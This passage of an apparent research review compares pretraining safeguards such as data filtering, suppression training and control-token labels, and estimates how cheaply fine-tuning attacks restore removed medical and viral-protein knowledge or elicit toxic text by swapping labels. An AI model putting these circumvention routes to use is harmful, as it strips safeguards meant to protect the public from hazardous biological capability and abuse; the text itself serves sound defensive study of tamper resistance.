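Rathi and Radford lost most of the benefit of filtering when they started it 40% of the way through pretraining. Delaying suppression has a different effect. Glarou and Jaggi always filtered the corpus from the beginning and varied only the point at which suppression began. They kept the number of suppression steps the same and chose c to give roughly equal general loss. The table shows how much fine-tuning was needed to restore medical knowledge, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering alone.

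| Parameters | From the start | From 20% of pretraining | From 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | – | 16.0 |

Starting suppression 60% of the way through training gave the most resistance at every model size but also did more damage to biology. At 521 million parameters, the late start raised the biology loss by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for suppression from the beginning. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that medical and general knowledge share many features early in training, so early suppression may disrupt both. They also suggest that larger models separate the two sooner.

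They conclude that starting early becomes more attractive as models grow. Their biology results support this, as the advantage of an early start increased with each step up in size. The results on resistance are less clear. Suppression from the start gave 83% as much resistance as a late start in the smallest model, 60% in the next and 85% in the largest. They did not repeat the test at 1.03 billion parameters, and they pretrained each model only once.

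### Where the advantage over token removal ends

Measured by PubMed loss, DETER took about nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as token removal. But that fine-tuning attack stopped as soon as the PubMed loss matched the baseline's. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on the largest model to 16 million tokens, equal to 0.08% of its pretraining data, and measured the model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions.

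At the end of the attack, the DETER model was still worse at medicine than the document-filtered one, but it no longer had an advantage over token removal. The same happened at 521 million parameters, where the longer attack used 8 million tokens. Token removal caught up earlier in the larger model, which suggests that the passages document filtering leaves behind may matter more as models grow.

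The classifier's mistakes also affect DETER. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model trains on it normally, and suppression can counteract this only if its effect extends beyond the suppression documents. Wrongly putting a harmless document in the suppression set does more damage than wrongly removing it, because the model trains against it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose their suppression documents cautiously. About 94% were medical according to the classifier's test labels, but they included only about half of the medical documents. Glarou and Jaggi propose adding suppression to token removal but did not test this.

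## What it costs an attacker to restore removed knowledge

Fine-tuning eventually undid every safeguard in the medical experiments, although DETER took about 20 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering. According to Premise 4, the extra fine-tuning would hinder a real attacker. Whether it would depends on the total amount required as well as the ratio, and researchers report that total in units that can make the same amount look large or small.

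### Steps, tokens, shares and dollars

Steps are the hardest unit to compare because the number of tokens per step varies. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 10,000 steps of roughly 30,000 tokens each. A later attack on protein models ran for half as many steps but processed more than four times as many tokens.

Token counts are easier to compare, but the same text costs more to train on in a larger model. By the usual estimate, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. If a chip can perform F operations per second, achieves a fraction u of that speed in practice and rents for p dollars an hour, then

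cost in dollars = p · 6ND / (3,600 · u · F)

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues assume an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 34% of that speed and renting for $4 an hour. At these rates, undoing document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model takes about two seconds and costs a fifth of a cent. Undoing DETER costs about four cents, which is twenty times as much but still negligible. However, nobody would have much reason to attack a model that weak.

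Researchers also report the number of tokens used in an attack as a share of the pretraining tokens. The model has the same number of parameters in the attack as in pretraining, so this is also roughly the share of pretraining compute. It indicates how much of the developer's work an attacker can reuse, but an attacker with a fixed budget cares more about the cost in dollars.

| Removed subject and model | Tokens in the attack | Share of pretraining tokens | Computing cost | Result |
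|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, document filtering, 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Under 1 cent | Matched the baseline's loss |
| Medicine, DETER, 1.03 billion parameters | 2.09 million | 0.01% | About 4 cents | Matched the baseline's loss |
| Biological threats, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | 0.06% | About $50 | Test scores stayed below the baseline's |
| Viral proteins, 3 billion parameters | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 | Matched the baseline's loss |

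The dollar figures cover only the computing time of one run. They leave out the cost of finding suitable text, the attacker's skill and any failed attempts. For example, Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, chose the learning rate that restored each model fastest and counted only the tokens used at that rate.

### Filtering viral proteins

Developers already release biological models trained on filtered data. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as an ordinary language model learns from text, and a genome model learns from DNA. These models are easy to modify because they are smaller than the leading general-purpose models and typically have open weights. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open,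 a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Neither model provides a full test of Premise 4. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM3-open's filter made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. That result does not show how well the filter would withstand fine-tuning. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes its filter had excluded, and some of its dual-use abilities (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) improved. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss fine-tuning reversed.

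Maiwald and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered models, which made the comparison possible. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Their models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. They tested four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did:

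| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Viruses from families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Viruses from families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |

The next table shows how the tier 1 filter changed performance on viral proteins. The last column gives the change in rank correlation between the model's predictions of how damaging each mutation is and laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

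| Parameters | Increase in viral loss | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. Filtering therefore mainly affected viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found with text. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. On non-viral mutations, the filtered models gained as much as the unfiltered ones.

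The third test was whether the models' internal activations could show which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. At 3 billion parameters, the tier 1 filter lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it slightly on other proteins. The broader tier 0 filter hurt viral predictions more, especially in the largest model, with almost no extra harm to predictions for other proteins.

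The effect behind these averages was very uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in viral loss in the 3-billion-parameter tier 1 model. The average correlation fell by 0.342 on six sets of mutation measurements from retroviruses, but by only 0.018 on nine sets from the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse.

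The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and at the two largest model sizes, filtering tended to reduce performance most on the virus families that the unfiltered models predicted best. A filter can't remove an ability that the model would not have gained without it. But a developer worried about a particular family can't rely on the average to show that the filter worked for that family.

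### Restoring the viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral sequences. They counted a model as recovered when it first matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They checked only at intervals, so each result is a range. The table shows the cost of restoring tier 0 models' loss on the most expensive group, which combines viruses that infect bacteria with unclassified viruses. The token counts and the smaller dollar amounts follow from their reported compute and training settings.

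| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

The two smallest models had recovered by the first check, at a cost of less than 15 cents. Pretraining the largest model would cost about $19,000 on the same assumptions, so an attacker who starts from the filtered model avoids nearly all of that expense. Restoring average performance on viral mutations cost even less, about $16 to $23 for the largest model.

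The recovered models also behaved like unfiltered ones in later training. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest models further on laboratory measurements, the recovered model's correlation on new viral measurements was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.063 lower. Recovery was incomplete on some individual sets of measurements, where correlations remained as much as 0.136 lower.

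At 650 million parameters, restoring viral performance slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026. That was more harm than the filter had done, but far less than the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that the attack closed, so an attacker interested in viruses would probably accept it.

The exact amount of work an attacker needs to restore removed knowledge is uncertain. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so a model trained for longer might take more work to restore. But they tried only one kind of attack, and another may take less work. They also measured performance on viral proteins in general, and nobody has established how such scores relate to a person's ability to cause harm.

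### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to restore removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues report the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups set the length of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same number of tokens, so the share rises whenever the attack needs more tokens. Rathi and Radford used about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text, and the share could fall even if the attack needed more tokens.

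Glarou and Jaggi also used 20 tokens per parameter. In their results for document filtering, whether a larger model was easier to restore depended on the measure. Their largest model was nine times the size of their smallest, and undoing the filter took 0.10 million tokens, down from 0.13 million. As a share of pretraining, the attack was about one-twelfth the size. But each token took more computation to process, so the total computation needed rose about sevenfold.

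The choice of denominator doesn't explain everything, because larger protein models also needed more tokens to regain the removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer, since larger models usually learn more from the same data. The larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind their baselines, and this outweighed the faster learning. The smallest models had lost very little, so there was little to restore.

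The trend is less certain at the largest model sizes. Judging by loss, the 650-million-parameter model needed between 0.92 and 1.05 billion tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 0.79 and 1.31 billion. These ranges overlap, so the larger model may have needed no more text than the smaller one. The mutation results are better evidence for an increase, with a range of 0.13 to 0.26 billion tokens for the smaller model and 0.26 to 0.39 billion for the larger.

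Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle to attackers for much larger models. If the number of tokens stayed the same, the cost would rise in proportion to the number of parameters, and restoring the knowledge in a model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. This would discourage a casual attacker but not a small company or a well-funded group. Compute would become a serious barrier only if the number of tokens also grew a great deal, and nobody has tested whether it does on models anywhere near this size.

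### Whether the 6.9-billion-parameter model recovered

The longest attack on a filtered language model is still the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 305 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one run cost about $50. They interpret the reported 17 hours on two H200 chips as the total for all four attack runs. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost $170 at their price of $5 per chip-hour.

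The lower figure seems more likely. By the formula above, the attack would take about 10 hours on a single H100, which has similar computing power. Either way, the attack takes far less compute than pretraining, which took about 15,600 chip-hours for each model.

Maiwald and colleagues say it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted the same attack and still scored below the baseline at the end. The $50 therefore bought only a partial recovery. The cost of a full recovery is unknown and could be much higher.

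Running the same attack ten times longer would cost about $500, which most attackers could afford. But the original attack already made two passes over all 24,453 papers in the forget set, and more passes might add little, so an attacker might need new text more than extra computing time.

### Why the medical filters gave way sooner

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, 0.10 million tokens of further training were enough to undo document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* models were still short of their baseline after 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many. The main reason is probably that the two papers defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi considered the model recovered once it predicted new PubMed papers as well as the baseline did, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions.

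The papers in the WMDP forget set average about 6,200 tokens. At that length, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers, which can cover only a tiny part of medicine. Much of the improvement must have come from learning the style of medical articles, or from knowledge the filter had missed. The baseline was trained mainly on educational web pages, so it had seen few research papers and its performance was easy to match.

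Matching a baseline's loss is not always easier than matching its task performance. The largest protein model took about two to five times as many tokens to match the baseline's loss as to match its mutation predictions. Researchers therefore can't convert one kind of threshold into another with a fixed multiplier.

The filters also differed in how much they missed. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of labelled documents on a fairly narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter let many short medical passages through, so the attacker starts with a model that already knows some medicine. These missed passages can't explain most of the difference in results, because removing medical tokens from those pages as well only about doubled the text the attack needed.

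Measured resistance also depends on the strength of the attack. In the medical experiments, the researchers picked the best learning rate for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues report results at only one learning rate. Qi and colleagues had earlier shown that stronger settings can greatly reduce a defence's apparent durability, so the 6.9-billion-parameter models may be less resistant than reported.

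The larger model had also trained for longer, on about 80 tokens per parameter compared with 20 in the medical experiments, so its baseline had probably learned more that an attacker would need to restore. Nobody has varied the threshold, filter, attack and model size one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. For hazardous knowledge, tests of what a model can answer are more relevant than its loss on journal articles. On those tests, filtering has lasted much longer than 0.10 million tokens.

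### Whether good data is hard to find

O'Brien and colleagues expect the bottleneck for an attacker to be good training text, not computing power. They cite Li and colleagues' report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that an attacker's training data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take significant expert effort. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP, which its makers designed to be fairly harmless.

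The $200,000 probably overstates what an attacker would need to spend on text like WMDP's. That money also paid for test questions and for other subjects, such as cybersecurity. The biology forget set consists of existing papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and much of the expert work was deciding which papers mattered. An attacker who wants one procedure may need far fewer papers, and could put a useful one in the prompt without fine-tuning the model.

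Still, good text should be hardest to find for knowledge that is unpublished or scattered, or that only a specialist would recognise as correct, and easiest to find for well-organised public data.

Viral sequences are in the second group. Public databases hold large numbers of them, each labeled with its source organism, and the labels that let a developer filter the sequences also make them easy for anyone else to find. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of obtaining data out of their estimate for this reason. Premise 4 fails for viral sequences because the attacker needs only free data and less than $80 of computing. It remains plausible for scarce expert knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort spent on a dataset and the harm it could do in fine-tuning is poorly understood.

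Governments and database operators could try to make hazardous biological data scarcer. *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) argues for controls on such data, and the protein experiments offer some support. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only certain viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, it became worse mainly at those families, apparently because data from other viruses could not make up for the missing examples. Restricting access to new data on a dangerous family might therefore limit what an attacker could restore, but it would not affect sequences that people have already downloaded.

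Such controls would have gaps even for new data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral mutation tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. But some of the lost ability came back without any viral data, whereas fine-tuning on Wikipedia had restored none of the hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Mutation measurements from other organisms are much closer to viral mutation data than Wikipedia articles are to virology, so a developer can't assume that all fine-tuning on harmless data is equally safe.

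## Training on undesired text with labels attached

The attacks described so far restored knowledge, whereas rudeness is a propensity. Insults, like medical terms, appear in small amounts all over the web, so deleting every page that contains one would also remove a lot of ordinary text. Conditional training keeps these pages and labels their good and bad parts. This doesn't meet the condition in Premise 2 that the model never sees the subject, so any protection has to come from how the model learns the undesired text.

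In an early version, described in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), researchers put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front of some documents and continued pretraining GPT-2 on them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used labels from the start of pretraining and compared them with four other ways of using the same feedback. Software scored all the text, so the "human preferences" in the title are indirect.

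### One insult under four objectives

Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments, s_1 to s_n, which are sentences of prose or lines of code. A scoring program gives each segment a score R(s_i), and higher is better. Ordinary pretraining ignores the scores and minimises

L = −Σ log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1})

Filtering uses the same loss for documents whose average score is above a threshold t, and sets the loss to zero for the rest:

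L = −Σ log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}) if average R(s_i) > t, otherwise 0

Conditional training puts a control token c_i in front of every segment. This token is "good" if R(s_i) ≥ t and "bad" if it is lower. The model then trains on the labelled text in the ordinary way:

L = −log p(c_1, s_1, …, c_n, s_n)

Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss for segments above the threshold and a penalty for the others:

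L = −Σ_{R(s_i) > t} log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}) − α · Σ_{R(s_i) ≤ t} Σ_j log(1 − p(s_ij | everything before it))

Here s_ij is the j-th token of segment i, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The scoring program might give a low score only to the middle sentence of this paragraph: "The council met on Tuesday. The mayor is a worthless idiot. The motion passed by six votes to three." That one low score could pull the paragraph's average below the filter's threshold.

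| Objective | First and third sentences | The insult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The model learns to predict them | The model learns to predict it |
| Filtering | The model never sees them | The model never sees it |
| Conditional training | The model learns to predict them after a "good" token | The model learns to predict it after a "bad" token |
| Unlikelihood | The model learns to predict them | The model learns to make each of its tokens less probable |

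The unlikelihood penalty is larger for tokens that the model considers more probable, whether or not they are harmful. For a token with a probability of 0.5, −log(1 − p) is 0.69, but for one with a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01. A model probably assigns a much higher probability to "is" after "The mayor" than to "idiot" later in the sentence, so most of the penalty falls on a harmless word. This may be one reason the unlikelihood model in the toxicity task became very bad at predicting the last word of ordinary passages. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a related but more selective method, which estimates which training tokens contribute to toxic output and suppresses those. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in untreated models, and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO.

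The last two objectives change how much each segment counts. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a segment's ordinary loss by exp(R(s_i)/β), where β is a constant, so higher-scoring segments have more influence. Advantage-weighted regression instead uses the difference between the segment's score and a running estimate of the expected score at that point.

Korbak and colleagues generated text from conditionally trained models in the toxicity and personal-data tasks by supplying a "good" token at the start and then setting the probability of generating either label to zero. Otherwise, the model could produce a "bad" token partway through and continue with text to match.

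### Results at 124 million parameters

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal data such as addresses and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the language's standard style guide. To test a model, they generated 4,096 samples of text and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. A model that had learned to produce undesired text those programs fail to detect would therefore look better than it was.

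Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score (the probability of toxicity according to a classifier) by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score was still falling when training ended.

To measure general ability, the researchers calculated how far each model's probabilities diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, or Codex, a related model for code. In all three tasks, no other feedback method beat conditional training on both this measure and the amount of undesired text. The two reward-weighted methods did poorly on both. Filtering came first or second at reducing undesired text, but in the personal data and code tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method.

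For a large developer, filtering may reduce a model's ability less than that penalty suggests. Korbak and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed by repeating the documents that passed the filter, whereas a developer with more text could use new documents. Divergence from GPT-3 is also a rough measure of ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the model trained on text filtered to remove personal data scored 71.4 after fine-tuning, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model and 72.5 for the conditionally trained one. On programming problems, filtering was the only feedback method that matched ordinary pretraining when each model had 100 attempts.

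The researchers also had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts to provoke bad output. In each of ten rounds, they gave it some of the most effective prompts so far, and it wrote 20 more. After the last round, the conditionally trained models' average scores on toxicity and personal data were up to ten times better than the ordinary models'. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model.

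The averages don't show the conditionally trained model's weakness on personal data. The most effective prompt against it, a list of email addresses, produced a score of 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the ordinary model. Scores under every method were still getting worse after the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done more damage.

### Feedback throughout or only at the end

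The most direct evidence on when to intervene comes from Korbak and colleagues, who took copies of the ordinary models after 50% and 90% of the pretraining tokens, then fine-tuned each with feedback for about as many tokens as remained. The table gives the results for personal data, where lower scores are better.

| When the model trained with feedback | Tokens with feedback | Personal-data score |
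|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% | 0.33 billion | 0.0023 |

The score is the number of detected items per character of output, so the first model produced one item about every 770 characters and the last produced one about every 430. Korbak and colleagues call feedback throughout pretraining two to three times as effective as the shortest fine-tuning, but the ratio of these scores is only 1.8. The detector also counts the names of people, places and organisations, so many of the items were probably harmless.

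The difference was larger under adversarial prompts. The model trained with feedback throughout pretraining took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the personal-data score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. Across the tasks, models trained with feedback throughout always resisted the prompts better than models given feedback only in the last 10% of training, and usually better than those given it only in the last 50%.

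The experiment does not separate the effects of starting early and having more feedback. The model given feedback throughout training received ten times as much as the model given feedback only in the last 10%, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that the result depends closely on the amount of feedback. The fine-tuned models also had to learn the control tokens from scratch. Their behaviour and general ability became noticeably worse during the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning with labels, which was nearly a third of the shortest run of 330 million tokens.

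However, 10% of the training budget is a large share for fine-tuning. The paper cites other work that used between 0.1% and 1.6%. A typical developer would therefore give the model much less feedback after pretraining, though usually on more carefully chosen examples than scored web text.

The fine-tuning in this comparison was also supervised. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, so they provide no evidence that labels in pretraining beat the reinforcement learning that commercial developers use. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), states the conclusion more narrowly, claiming an advantage only over feedback confined to supervised fine-tuning. An Alignment Forum post with the same title as the 2023 paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human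 Preferences*, says reinforcement learning would probably need less data to produce a useful assistant, and suggests that labels in pretraining could reduce how much reinforcement learning is necessary.

The post also proposes an explanation, the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", which is that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour. It cites evidence that large models tend to retain their training data while they learn new tasks, but acknowledges that this is circumstantial because a model trained specifically to forget might behave differently.

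### Labels in larger models

At about the same time, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested labels on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They divided the corpus into 2,000-token samples and put a plain-English label, such as "This is a non-toxic post," in front of many of them. Each model then continued about 100,000 prompts 25 times each. With a non-toxic label in front of the prompt, the probability of at least one toxic continuation was 61% lower than for an ordinary model, while filtering lowered it by 17%.

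Most of the advantage over filtering came from the label in the prompt, which made the reduction in toxicity 54 percentage points larger on average across four combinations of model size and amount of training data. The filter also removed only the 4% of samples with the highest toxicity scores. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced these with other text, and the filtered models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard language tests. This supports the suspicion that repeated text caused some of the penalty that Korbak and colleagues found.

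The models trained on labelled text were also slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting offensive text. That is a reason to keep such text in the training data, for example if a developer wants to use the model for content moderation.

Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, a large language model it announced in 2023. According to Synced (2023), a technology news site, the tokens allow control over toxicity when the model is running. Korbak and colleagues say that PaLM 2 got good results with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data. But *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open training corpus and reviews how other developers prepared theirs, found too little detail about Google's method to reproduce it. PaLM 2 is therefore good evidence that a large developer can use labels in practice, but weak evidence about how well they work.

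Labels can reduce toxicity without mentioning it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models that learned to associate text with its source. Their output was significantly less toxic when it started with the address of English Wikipedia. The address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, but by less.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is a closer counterpart to the comparison between early and late feedback. It used models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used. Maini, Goyal and colleagues inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of the passages' length. They generated text with SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

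They then fine-tuned the models on benign mathematics problems and tested them with harmful requests. The model that had seen the warning token throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of the requests, compared with about 30% for a model that saw it only during instruction tuning. This extends the earlier result to larger models and to models whose weights have since been changed, though the fine-tuning was not intended to undo the safeguard.

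The gap between 8% and 30% probably makes early labelling look more important than it is. The model with early labels also seems to have trained on rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals, while the other model had ordinary pretraining. In a separate test, Maini and colleagues found that these additions alone lowered compliance after benign fine-tuning from 38.8% to 20.0%. The warning tokens and SafeBeam would then account for the drop from 20% to 8%, about half of the difference between the two models.

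In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the warning tokens, rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text rated safe.

With SafeBeam, models were generally safest when the labels were introduced at the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the safest models before fine-tuning were those that first saw labels 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and introducing them at about 20% worked best after benign fine-tuning. Under SafeBeam, models that first saw labels later also resisted adversarial prompts better. These models had seen fewer labelled and rewritten documents, so the number of such documents alone cannot explain the results.

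Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam depends on a reliable association between the warning token and harmful text, which the model can build up throughout pretraining. A simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most easily in the activations of models that had the tokens from the start, which supports this explanation. For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model may learn safe behaviour more thoroughly once it has a good grasp of language.

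Sam and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Korbak and colleagues, because the models given labels late in the two experiments had different earlier training. Sam and colleagues' models had trained on safe text, while Korbak and colleagues' models had already learned to imitate insults and personal data. Together, the experiments suggest that avoiding training on unlabelled harmful text matters more than introducing labels at the very beginning.

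### What remains behind the "bad" label

Korbak and colleagues' attacks all used prompts, with the "good" token still in place. Someone who has downloaded the weights can replace that token with the "bad" one. According to a reply on the team's behalf in the comments on the Alignment Forum post, the models then tend to generate toxic text. They don't always do so, because the team labelled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good", so much ordinary text was labelled "bad".

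The same discussion raises the possibility of deleting the "bad" token before releasing a model, or of blocking the corresponding direction in the activations. Deletion would remove the easiest way to get toxic text, but it would remove only a single vector, while the ability to continue an insult depends on weights throughout the network. An attacker could search for another vector with the same effect, or fine-tune the model to produce insults after a "good" token. Conditional training also lacks the last step of SGTM and GRAM, in which the developer removes the weights trained on the unwanted text.

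Conditional training is a poor way to remove hazardous knowledge. If a developer labels a virology paper "bad", the model still learns the virology, and an attacker only has to recover it. This doesn't meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because the final weights still depend on what the paper contained. The same applies to a memorised private phone number. Premise 3 therefore gives no reason to expect conditional training to resist adversarial fine-tuning any better than refusal training does.

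Labelling may have less of a disadvantage compared with filtering when the hazard is a behaviour, because even a filtered model might learn to insult people from a few examples. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning filtered, labelled and refusal-trained models on the same toxic text and measuring how many tokens each needs to become as toxic as an unfiltered baseline. The experiments with labels have instead used adversarial prompts and benign fine-tuning.

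The protection also depends on whoever runs the model. The 61% reduction in toxicity at NVIDIA required a non-toxic label in the prompt, and SafeBeam works only if the user generates text with it. Anyone with an open-weight model can remove the protection without fine-tuning, by leaving out the label and using ordinary sampling. A company that serves its model through an interface controls both the label and the sampling method, so labels are much better suited to closed models.

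## Filtering for harmful behaviour compared with filtering for facts

Conditional training keeps insults in the corpus. Some researchers object to filtering them out because they think a model must know what harmful text looks like before it can avoid writing it. A person who has never heard a slur might repeat one without knowing that it is offensive. If language models are similar, filtering out toxic text could make a model harder to correct.

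Some of the evidence for this objection dates from 2023, when Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas (cited in Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*). But a model that is worse at identifying toxic text won't necessarily write more of it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model was trained on hardly any medical text, yet it refused medical questions more often than its baseline. Testing the objection therefore requires measuring what models write, preferably after post-training.

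### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages with almost no toxic content, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of it. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

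They expected the posts to help because of how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. The overlap for concept i is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over every other concept j

where v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for politics. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity would then also shift them by 0.8 units along the politics direction, which could damage the model's writing on politics.

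In a tiny transformer trained on 12 artificial sequences, the directions for rare sequences overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples. In the billion-parameter models, they trained a simple classifier on each attention head to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% toxic data than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. This suggests a somewhat clearer internal direction for toxicity. It is only indirect evidence of less overlap, because a classifier can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with another concept's.

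The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering, which shifts the activations of chosen attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried DPO, a form of preference training that other researchers have used to teach refusals. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

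| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
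| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on toxic text started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after weak steering or DPO. With steering, the benefit peaked when 10% of the data was toxic. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points from the toxic data.

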